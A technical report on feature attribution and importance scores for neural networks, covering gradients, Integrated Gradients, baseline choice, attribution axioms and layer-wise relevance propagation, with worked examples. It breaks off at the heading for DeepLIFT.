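# Feature attribution and importance measures for neural networks: what they claim to explain and how they are validated

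## What an importance score is and what it can claim

Feature attribution gives each input or internal part of a machine-learning model a number for how much that part mattered to something the model produced. These numbers are called attributions or importance scores, and a heatmap of them drawn over an image is called a saliency map. Engineers use the scores to check whether a model relies on the evidence it should, and scientists use them to look for patterns in data that a model has found but they have not. Businesses use them too. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms and found that 81% of those already using AI used some explainability method, most often feature importance (72%) and Shapley additive explanations (64%).

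This report treats a neural network as a function that takes in numbers and returns numbers. For a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. For a loan application, they are the values in the columns of a table, such as age and income, and for a text, they are lists of numbers that stand for tokens (words or pieces of words). The network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and repeats this over many layers. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed during attribution. A very common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$.

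A network that sorts things into classes ends with one raw score per class, the logit. A language model does the same with one logit for every token that could come next. A formula called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 4, about 0.73 and 0.27.

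An attribution method can explain only one number at a time, called the attribution target, which the user has to choose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit of a chosen class. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the problem for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability. A feature that adds 3 to every logit has a large effect on each logit but no effect on which class wins. Scores for a single logit therefore describe part of the network's computation, while scores for the difference between two logits describe its decision for one class over the other. The same feature can rank high in one set of scores and low in the other.

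A "feature" here is anything that receives a score, such as an input, a neuron, a larger component, or a direction in the network's internal activations (the numbers that pass between layers). *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for scoring inputs with methods for scoring internal components and finds the same techniques in both: changing something and watching the output, taking gradients, and fitting a simple linear model to the network's behavior. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, scores on inputs show which inputs matter but not how the network processes them. The same calculations can trace some of that processing when applied to activations layer by layer.

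### Gradients, baselines and completeness

The gradient is the list of slopes of the output, one for each feature. The slope for feature $i$, written $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the change in the output per unit of change in $x_i$, for a change small enough that the slope stays constant. If the slope is 3, raising $x_i$ by 0.001 raises the output by about 0.003. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in a single backward pass, whereas altering features one by one takes a separate run of the network for each. This saves a lot of computation when an image has a million pixels, which explains much of the gradient's popularity.

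Unlike a slope, most importance scores compare the input with something else, because saying that a feature mattered usually means that the result would have been different without it. Sundararajan and colleagues base this argument on how people assign blame, which is by tacitly comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For a network, absence has to be represented by a baseline, which can be a single reference input, such as a black image, or a distribution of inputs. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices, including all zeros, the average of the data, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image.

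None of these is neutral in every application. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For images of white digits, they used zeros to match the black background. For DNA, where an all-zero input doesn't represent any sequence, they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled versions of the original sequence.

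Once a baseline $x'$ is in place, one can ask that the scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for an input $x$ account for the whole difference in output between the two:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property is called completeness, or summation-to-delta by Shrikumar and colleagues. It lets each score be read as one feature's share of the difference between the model's output for the input and its output at the baseline. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, the scores add up to nearly the entire output, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues recommend such baselines.

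Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. With two features and a difference of 1, the scores (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (100, −99) all satisfy it. The formal definition of an attribution method is even less restrictive. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines it as any mapping from an input and a function to one number per feature, so a procedure that scored every pixel by its distance from the top left corner would qualify. A score's meaning must therefore come from the claim that a person makes with it.

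### An example with two features

Shrikumar and colleagues drew a tiny network that makes the trouble visible:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

At the baseline (0, 0), the ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1, so the network outputs 0. At the input (1, 1), the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so the network outputs 1. Between these points, the network's output rises with $x_1 + x_2$ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the network computes a logical "or".

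The input (1, 1), with a sum of 2, lies well inside the flat part, so both slopes are 0. Deleting $x_1$ by setting it to its baseline value of 0 gives $f(0, 1) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 1$, the same output as before. By symmetry, deleting $x_2$ alone also leaves the output unchanged. Deleting both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

How important, then, is $x_1$? The arithmetic is trivial, the function is in full view, and the question still has several answers.

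| Question about $x_1$ at the input (1, 1) | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would a tiny change in it do? | slope at (1, 1) | 0 |
| What would deleting it do? | $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$ | 0 |
| What does it add to the baseline on its own? | $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$ | 1 |
| What is its share of the rise, if interchangeable features get equal shares? | $\tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,1) - f(0,0)]$ | 1/2 |
| Does it carry information about the label? | requires data | $f$ alone does not settle it |

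*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives formulas for common importance scores, including the value of a feature taken alone, the loss from removing it from the full set, and the Shapley value, which averages what a feature adds over all the orders in which features could be added. For $x_1$, these three scores are 1, 0 and 1/2.

### Four kinds of claim

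Sensitivity describes how the output would respond to a tiny change in an input, and the gradient measures it exactly. This is useful for someone who wants to shift the output while changing the input as little as possible, but it is a poor guide to what produced the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The slopes show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, then 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars come from the first, so the ranking reverses even though the model is linear.

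Nonlinearity can reduce a slope to zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example of a single ReLU whose incoming sum is −2. Every slope is zero at that point, although a large enough change in the inputs would switch the unit on. A zero slope is therefore evidence of little more than the function being flat at that point.

A claim about contribution states how much of the difference between the output and its baseline value belongs to each feature. Completeness is based on this claim, which gives 105,000 and 10,000 in the investment model with a baseline of zero. Linear models are easy to divide this way because each feature's part doesn't depend on the other features. In the two-feature network, the answer 1/2 follows only if we add a principle, such as equal treatment of interchangeable features. If we instead change $x_1$ first and credit it with the resulting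 change in the output, it gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0, which add up to the same total. The baseline matters as much. If it is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), the output equals its baseline value, so there is no difference to divide.

Hidden units can receive contributions too. If $h$ is the ReLU's output, then $f = 1 - h$. Between the baseline and the input, $h$ falls from 1 to 0, which accounts for the entire rise in the output. The slope of $f$ with respect to $h$ is −1 everywhere, so the gradient becomes zero only when it is propagated back through the ReLU.

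A removal effect is the change in a model's output when a feature is removed. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing methods all simulate removal but differ in how they remove the feature, which model behavior they then examine, and how they summarize the results as one number per feature. Removing a feature can mean setting it to zero, averaging over the values it might have had, or training a new model without it. The behavior can be a single prediction or the error over a dataset. The choice of removal method can change the measured effect. At the input (1, 1), setting the hidden unit $h$ to zero leaves the output unchanged because $h$ is already zero, but setting it to its baseline value of 1 lowers the output to 0.

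Redundancy is the more basic difficulty. Ideally, a feature's score would equal the effect of removing it, and the scores of a group would add up to the effect of removing the group. In the two-feature network that would require $a_1 = 0$, $a_2 = 0$ and $a_1 + a_2 = 1$, which is impossible because one number per feature cannot represent interactions between features. More generally, Ancona and colleagues proved that the scores from the five methods they studied match the removal effects of groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves as if it were.

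The same thing happens in a working network. Ancona and colleagues took an image of a handwritten zero and set its pixels to zero one after another, following the rankings from two methods. One method ranked pixels by the effect of removing each one alone. The other, Integrated Gradients, averages slopes between the baseline and the input. The first ranking changed the output faster initially, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking changed it more. Ancona and colleagues attribute this to the many pixels in the middle of the image that made little difference individually but a large difference together.

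Association is a different kind of claim because it is about the data. A feature is associated with the label (the true answer that the model is trained to predict) if it carries information about that label. We can't determine this from the formula for $f$. Suppose the label always equals $x_2$. If $x_1$ is an independent coin flip, it carries no information about the label, but if $x_1$ is a copy of $x_2$, it carries as much as $x_2$ does.

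A network can depend heavily on a feature that has no association with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. Let $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where $Y$ is the label and $X_2$ is noise independent of $Y$. The best linear model adds the two inputs, which recovers $Y$ exactly. Both inputs have a slope of 1, even though $X_2$ alone cannot predict $Y$. The model uses $X_2$ only to cancel the noise in $X_1$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A plausible real example is age in a model that predicts a disease from blood pressure. The disease may be unrelated to age, but normal blood pressure varies with age, so the model has to correct for it.

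Haufe and colleagues count it as a failure when a method gives suppressors a non-zero score. This seems too strong as a criticism of the scores themselves, since the fixed network does respond to $X_2$ and a sensitivity score of zero would be wrong. But their concern about how people read the scores is well founded. A doctor who rejects a model because it highlights something unrelated to the disease is treating the score as a measure of association, and so is a biologist who looks for disease genes among a model's top features.

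The opposite error can also occur, where an informative feature gets a low score. Harel and colleagues imagine data that record height in both centimeters and inches. A model may learn to use one column and ignore the other, so the two columns get different scores even though they are equally informative about the world.

None of the four claims is about what would happen if someone changed something in the world. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, changing the input value $X_2$ while holding $X_1$ fixed changes the model's output. Changing the real quantity behind $X_2$ does not, because $X_1$ shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. Neither change affects $Y$. Sarpong and Commey therefore distinguish attributions from causal effects, which require assumptions, rarely stated by users, about how the data were generated.

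### One input or a whole dataset

A local score concerns one input: what mattered for this applicant's loan. A global score concerns the model's behavior over a dataset: what matters for loans in general. (Ancona and colleagues use the same two words for something else, calling sensitivity "local" and contribution "global".)

A feature's global score does not always equal the average of its local scores. Harel and colleagues start by expecting the two to agree, since it would be odd for age to be crucial to a lending model overall but irrelevant to every applicant, and they prove that some scores cannot meet this expectation. Their example is marginal contribution importance, which gives a feature the largest gain it brings to any set of other features. Suppose that on one input either of two features is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, as in the two-feature network, and that on another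 input it takes both. Each feature's largest gain is 1 on both inputs, so its average local score is 1. But if we average the outputs over the two inputs before scoring, each feature adds 1/2 whether it comes first or last, so its global score is 1/2. The two results differ because marginal contribution importance takes a maximum. They agree for scores that average gains, such as the Shapley value.

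### Why the scores are hard to check

A score is faithful if it matches what the model does, and plausible if it matches what a person expects. People easily confuse the two because they usually judge a saliency map by looking at it. Ancona and colleagues warn that this favors methods whose maps highlight what the viewer considers evidence over methods that may match the network's behavior more closely.

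Importance scores for a real network on real data can't be checked directly, because nobody has a list of correct scores to compare them with. Suppose a map for the label "boat" highlights the water. The method may be wrong, or the network may really recognize boats by the water around them, and the map looks the same in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of had this problem. Deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring the change in output adds another possible explanation, because an image with holes in it may be unlike anything in the training data (an off-distribution input), and the output may drop for that reason alone.

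Comparing methods with one another does not solve the problem. Methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that agreement does not prove faithfulness either. In the two-feature network, the gradient and the single removal both give 0 to both features, even though the output rose from 0 to 1 and the network has no other inputs.

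## Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Gradient methods score a feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, taken either at the input or at a series of points leading up to it. They need only backpropagation, so they take little compute even for large networks. The methods differ in what they multiply the slopes by and which points they average them over, and these choices determine what a score means.

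### Slopes at the input

The plain gradient map is the oldest of these methods. For the score $f_c$ of a class $c$, each feature gets

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces gradient attribution to Simonyan and colleagues, who approximated the network near one image as a linear model and used the gradients of the class score as its coefficients. A color pixel has three inputs (red, green and blue), and their map shows the largest absolute gradient of the three. Because the map omits the sign, a viewer can't tell whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the class score.

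The map measures only sensitivity, which depends on the units of the inputs. A slope per degree Celsius is 1.8 times the slope per degree Fahrenheit, although the model behaves identically. This hardly matters for pixels, which all share a unit. In a loan model, though, ranking age against income by slope means comparing the effect of one year with the effect of one dollar.

Multiplying by the feature's value removes the dependence on scale:

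$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This method is called gradient times input. For a linear model with no constant term, it gives exact contributions, such as the 105,000 and 10,000 dollars in the investment example. For other networks, it extends the tangent at $x$ back to zero, as if the slope were constant. It also gives a score of 0 to every feature whose value is 0, whatever the slope.

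Slopes often fluctuate sharply from one pixel to the next, which makes the maps look noisy. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over $N$ copies of the input, each with random noise $\varepsilon_n$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ added:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f_c(x + \varepsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sarpong and Commey show that with many copies, this average is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the noise. SmoothGrad therefore measures the sensitivity of a smoothed version of the network, and the user chooses the amount of smoothing. Some versions average absolute slopes instead, and this interpretation doesn't apply to them. In the two-feature network at (1, 1), the slopes are 1 only for copies in which the noise pushes $x_1 + x_2$ below 1. That happens for about 8% of copies when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and about 24% when it is 1,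 so each feature's score is about 0.08 or 0.24.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on internal activations instead of pixels. Many image networks contain convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. The result is one grid of numbers per filter, called a feature map. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$ of the last such layer, computes one weight for each map, and adds up the weighted maps:

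$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad a_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \omega_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid, and $u, v$ mark a cell's position. A high score means that filters which on average favor class $c$ respond strongly in that region. The final ReLU hides regions that count against the class. Because each weight is an average over the whole grid, a cell can score high even if the slope at that cell is zero or negative. The map has the resolution of the last layer's grid, which is usually much coarser than the image.

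### Saturation

A function saturates when it rises and then goes flat, as the two-feature network has at (1, 1). The features that raised the output then have slopes of 0, so gradient times input also scores them 0. Sundararajan and colleagues rule out the simplest case with a requirement called sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ too, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient violates sensitivity in a one-input version of the network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, at the input 2 with a baseline of 0.

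Softmax adds another flat region. The slope of a class's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. Gradients of the probability can therefore be close to zero when the network is most confident. Using the logit as the attribution target avoids this, but any flat regions inside the network remain.

### Adding up slopes along a path

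Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting slopes on the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1 and mark how far along the straight line between them a point lies. Write $g(\alpha)$ for the network's output at that point and $s_i(\alpha)$ for the slope of feature $i$ there. The total rise of $g$ is the integral of its own slope, which by the chain rule is the sum of $(x_i - x'_i)\,s_i(\alpha)$ over all features. Integrating each term separately gives

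$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i \underbrace{(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 s_i(\alpha) \, d\alpha}_{a_i}$$

Each term on the right is one feature's score, so completeness follows from the construction. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) points out that the score is the feature's distance from its baseline value multiplied by the output's average slope with respect to that feature along the line.

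In the two-feature network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Both slopes are 1 on the first half of the path, where $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 on the second half. Each feature has an average slope of 0.5 and changes by 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5.

For a real network, a computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points:

$$a_i \approx (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} s_i\big(\tfrac{k}{m}\big)$$

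With $m = 1$ and a baseline of zero, this is gradient times input, which returns 0 here. With ten points, four fall on the rising part, so each feature gets 0.4 (software usually sets the slope at the kink to 0). With a hundred points, each gets 0.49. By completeness, the scores should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.8 with ten points and 0.98 with a hundred. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum. They found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring it within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

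### Small changes to the input

A small change in the input can completely change a gradient map. When the input to the two-feature network moves from (0.49, 0.49) to (0.51, 0.51), the output rises only from 0.98 to 1, but both slopes drop from 1 to 0. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which deliberate manipulation produced arbitrary maps with almost no change in the prediction.

Averaging along a path helps in this example, where the Integrated Gradients scores move only from 0.49 to 0.5, but it doesn't always help. Take $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which many image networks use, with a baseline of (0, 0). At the input (1, 1.01), the second feature is larger along the whole line from the baseline and gets the entire score of 1.01, but at (1.01, 1) the first feature gets it all. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the scores can be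 this sensitive to small input changes for a common class of functions, and identified another class for which they can change only at a limited rate.

### What the baseline decides

The baseline determines which comparison the scores explain. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which applies the same kind of integral to routes through a network, gives the example of a second image as the baseline. The scores then divide up the change in output between the two images, whereas with an empty baseline they divide up the output itself.

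Moving the baseline of the two-feature network from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) changes the scores from 0.5 each to 1/6 and 1/3. Between the new baseline and the input, the first feature changes by half as much as before, and the output rises by only 0.5.

The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. A black pixel equals its baseline value, so its score is zero even if the network relies on its color, as when it recognizes a blackbird by its color in an example from Lundstrom and colleagues. One remedy is to average the scores from a black and a white baseline.

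A low output at the baseline isn't enough either. Sundararajan and colleagues note that someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. Attribution scores relative to that image would partly reflect the tampering. They therefore want the baseline to contain no signal at all, which is harder to define outside photography. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that in climate and weather models, the average state may never occur, and even a line between two realistic states can cross physically meaningless ones.

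### Two identical networks with different scores

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether attribution scores depend on how the data are encoded. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units to recognize handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. It differed from the first only in the first layer's biases (the constants added to each unit's weighted sum), which they adjusted to cancel the shift. Both networks gave the same output for every image and were 98.3% accurate.

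Gradient times input can change even when a unit's output does not. Suppose a black pixel, with value 0, enters a unit with weight 2 and bias 0. Shifting the pixel's value to −1 and raising the bias to 2 keeps the sum at 0. The gradient is 2 in both versions, but gradient times input changes from 0 to −2.

Kindermans and colleagues also tried a shift that varied across pixels in a checkerboard pattern. The table includes Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and also needs a reference point.

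| Method and reference point | Same scores after subtracting 1 everywhere? | Same scores after the checkerboard shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | no | no |
| Integrated Gradients, all zeros | no | no |
| Integrated Gradients, lowest pixel value in the data | yes | no |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, zero reference | no | no |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, reference estimated from how the data vary | yes | yes |

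SmoothGrad passed if the method it averaged passed, and failed otherwise. After the checkerboard shift, the checkerboard appeared in the maps of the methods that failed. Kindermans and colleagues also used a drawing of a cat to design a shift that would make gradient times input produce a map they had chosen.

For Integrated Gradients, the problem comes from how the user specifies the baseline. If the baseline shifts with the data, $x - x'$ and all the scores stay the same. An all-zeros baseline was a black image for the first network and a white one for the second, so the two sets of scores were relative to different images. Setting the baseline to the lowest pixel value worked for the uniform shift but not for the checkerboard shift. A baseline therefore has to be defined by what it depicts, which is hard to do for the activations inside a network.

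Passing the test is weak evidence for a method. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals at each ReLU, also passed the test by giving identical maps for both networks, but its maps look much the same when random weights replace the trained ones.

### Why a straight line?

Any route from baseline to input can replace the straight line. If $\gamma(\alpha)$ is the position along the route, the scores are

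$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i} \, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha$$

The attributions always add up to the same total, but each feature's share depends on the path from the baseline to the input. In the two-feature network, changing $x_1$ first gives attributions of (1, 0), changing $x_2$ first gives (0, 1), and following the diagonal gives (0.5, 0.5).

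Sundararajan and colleagues justified the diagonal with axioms, which are properties that they thought any attribution method should have. Besides sensitivity and completeness, they listed four:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores. |
| Dummy | A feature that the function ignores gets 0. |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores. |
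| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values in the input and in the baseline get equal scores. |

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues for integrated gradients in two steps. First, only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Second, the straight line is the only path that respects symmetry. Implementation invariance is open to dispute if the aim is to explain the computation and not just its result.

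Neither step holds as stated. The first relies on a theorem by Friedman about dividing the cost of a joint project, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall when an input rises, so its scores must be allowed to be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that allowing negative scores also admits paths that double back. Such paths satisfy all four axioms but can give a negative score to a feature that only raises the output. Adding an axiom that forbids this leaves only the paths on which each feature moves in one direction, and weighted averages of them. Shapley values are one such average, taken over all the paths that change one feature at a time.

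The second step fails because the symmetry axiom does not constrain features with different values. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a path can be straight whenever the axiom applies and curved in all other cases.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument with new sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies. One set applies to methods that use a single path that never doubles back. It requires symmetry, and it requires scores to stay the same when a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model and baseline are adjusted to match. The second requirement forces the path to keep the same shape for all inputs and baselines, which rules out the bending paths.

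Another set of axioms includes proportionality. It requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the inputs. The two-feature network meets this condition, and at the input (3, 1) Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25. The Shapley value gives 0.5 each, because either feature alone is enough to raise the output to 1. Proportionality makes sense for investors who put different amounts into one fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for a network's inputs. The theorems are sound, but the method they single out depends on which axioms are chosen. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists.

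A hidden layer's activations form a vector, which researchers can describe in any coordinate system. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, adds the axiom that if one axis points along the activation vector, that axis should get all the credit. For example, a rotation can turn an activation of (3, 4) into (5, 0), which leaves the second coordinate inactive. Any path other than the straight line would leave the axis at some point and could give credit to inactive directions. The proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem, so it needs the same repair as the original argument. The post also acknowledges that it has no principled way to pick a baseline.

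One commenter on the post rejected completeness, arguing that no sensible method can satisfy it. The two-feature network gives this view some support, because scores that give the true effect of deleting each feature alone would violate completeness. In a reply, someone defended completeness as a way to keep scores on a fixed scale.

### New baselines and paths

Recent methods are meant to make the baseline less arbitrary. The established Expected Gradients method averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead draws them from the line between the original baseline and the input, and proves that this is equivalent to a single integral that gives more weight to later points on the line. The resulting attributions no longer satisfy completeness. With baselines spread evenly along the line, the two features of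 the running example get 1/8 each, because the extra weight falls on the half of the path where the output is flat. The attributions therefore sum to 1/4 instead of 1, and the missing 3/4 is the network's average output along the line minus its output at the original baseline.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) replaces Integrated Gradients' straight path with a geodesic, the shortest path when distance depends on how strongly the model responds. This method keeps the original axioms, except possibly symmetry.

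Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the reference by the network's output instead of its input, as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. Starting from the image, the algorithm changes the pixels step by step to bring the prediction closer to this reference, and adds up the slopes of the class's logit along the way. They compared it with ten other methods on six image classifiers. One test restores pixels in order of their scores and checks whether the accumulated scores track the model's confidence. FRInGe had the best average on five of the six classifiers. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.60, against 0.44 for Integrated Gradients and 0.58 for Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path gradually blurs the image. Blur Integrated Gradients did best on two tests of the ranking alone. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest this may be because those tests also remove pixels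 by blurring.

However, a network can be undecided about an image that still contains evidence, since small, unnatural changes might be enough to make its prediction neutral. FRInGe reduces this risk by penalizing speckled changes. The algorithm may also stop before the prediction is fully neutral, in which case completeness holds, up to numerical error, relative to the image it has reached.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses an integration path that follows a known graph of which features cause which. Suppose $x_1$ causes $x_2$, $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, and the model uses only $x_2$. Ordinary Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_2$, whereas the causal version gives it all to $x_1$, which the model does not use. The method deliberately violates the dummy axiom. Michiels and colleagues describe it as true to the data rather than to the model,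 and do not intend it for debugging.

In synthetic data with known causes, the causal version of Integrated Gradients ranked the features at the top of the graph almost perfectly in line with their true effects. It was also applied to a network that detects whether blood cells have been exposed to interferon, an immune signal, using a graph compiled from biological knowledge. There, it ranked the regulatory genes that respond to interferon higher than ordinary Integrated Gradients did. The ordinary version gave higher ranks to the genes whose own activity differed most between exposed and unexposed cells.

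## Relevance propagation and attention weights

Gradient methods pass the network's true slopes backward from the output. Another family also uses a single backward pass but replaces some slopes with hand-designed rules for dividing up credit. These rules can avoid problems like saturation, but they make the scores depend partly on the designer's choices.

### Dividing the output layer by layer

The best-known method of this kind is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP takes the output score, usually a logit, as the output's relevance. Starting with the difference between two logits instead gives a contrastive version. LRP then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, layer by layer, until it reaches the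 inputs. Under a requirement called conservation, the total relevance should stay the same in every layer, so that the input scores add up to the output score.

Conservation alone doesn't determine how to divide the relevance. Bach and colleagues gave an example of a rule that conserves the total but gives every feature the same sign as the output, so it hides any evidence against the prediction. They therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy.

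The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution to the unit's sum. If input $i$ has the value $x_i$ and reaches unit $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$. The unit's sum $z_j$ consists of these contributions and the bias $b_j$. The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to keep the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

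Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, which sum to 0.1. Without $\varepsilon$, the two inputs get relevances of 50 and −49. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they get 25 and −24.5, which sum to 0.5, so the stabilizer has absorbed half the relevance.

The alpha-beta rule avoids this by handling positive and negative contributions separately. If $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the sums of the positive and negative parts, including the bias, then

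$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Many papers put a minus sign before $\beta$ and require $\alpha - \beta = 1$. The choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ greatly affects the relevance each input receives. For a unit with a relevance of 2, contributions of 3 and −1, and no bias, the epsilon rule gives the inputs 3 and −1 if $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The alpha-beta rule gives them 2 and 0 with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, but 4 and −2 with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. With $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$, each input gets 1, even though the second one lowered the sum.

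### Biases, and when LRP equals gradient times input

In the two-feature network, the output is $1 - h$, where $h$ is the output of the ReLU and the constant 1 is the output unit's bias. At the input (1, 1), $h$ is 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. The epsilon rule therefore assigns all the relevance to the bias, and both features score 0.

Bach and colleagues let users redistribute the bias's share among the unit's inputs. In this network, $h$ would then get a relevance of 1. If that passes unchanged through the inactive ReLU, the proportional rule assigns 1 to each feature and −1 to the hidden unit's bias. Splitting this −1 equally between the features leaves each with 0.5, instead of the 0 it gets without redistribution.

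Bach and colleagues presented LRP as different from methods based on derivatives, since its rules don't require a differentiable network. But Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, showed that the epsilon rule reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks if the denominators include the biases and $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Consider relevance that flows from an output $k$ through an active hidden unit $j$ to an input $i$. The activations $a_j$ and $a_k$ cancel:

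$$\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{a_j} \cdot \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k} \cdot a_k = x_i \, w_{ij} w_{jk}$$

The product $w_{ij} w_{jk}$ is the slope along this route, and inactive units contribute nothing in either method. Summing over the routes gives the feature's value times its gradient, so in such networks the epsilon rule has the same problem with saturation as gradient times input.

Ancona and colleagues generalized this result to other nonlinear functions $\sigma$, showing that the epsilon rule always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ replaces the slope of $\sigma$. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are the same. The sigmoid, however, outputs 0.5 when $z$ is 0, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. They found that LRP failed to produce meaningful maps with sigmoids, and suggested that these large ratios concentrate the scores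 on a few features.

### DeepLIFT

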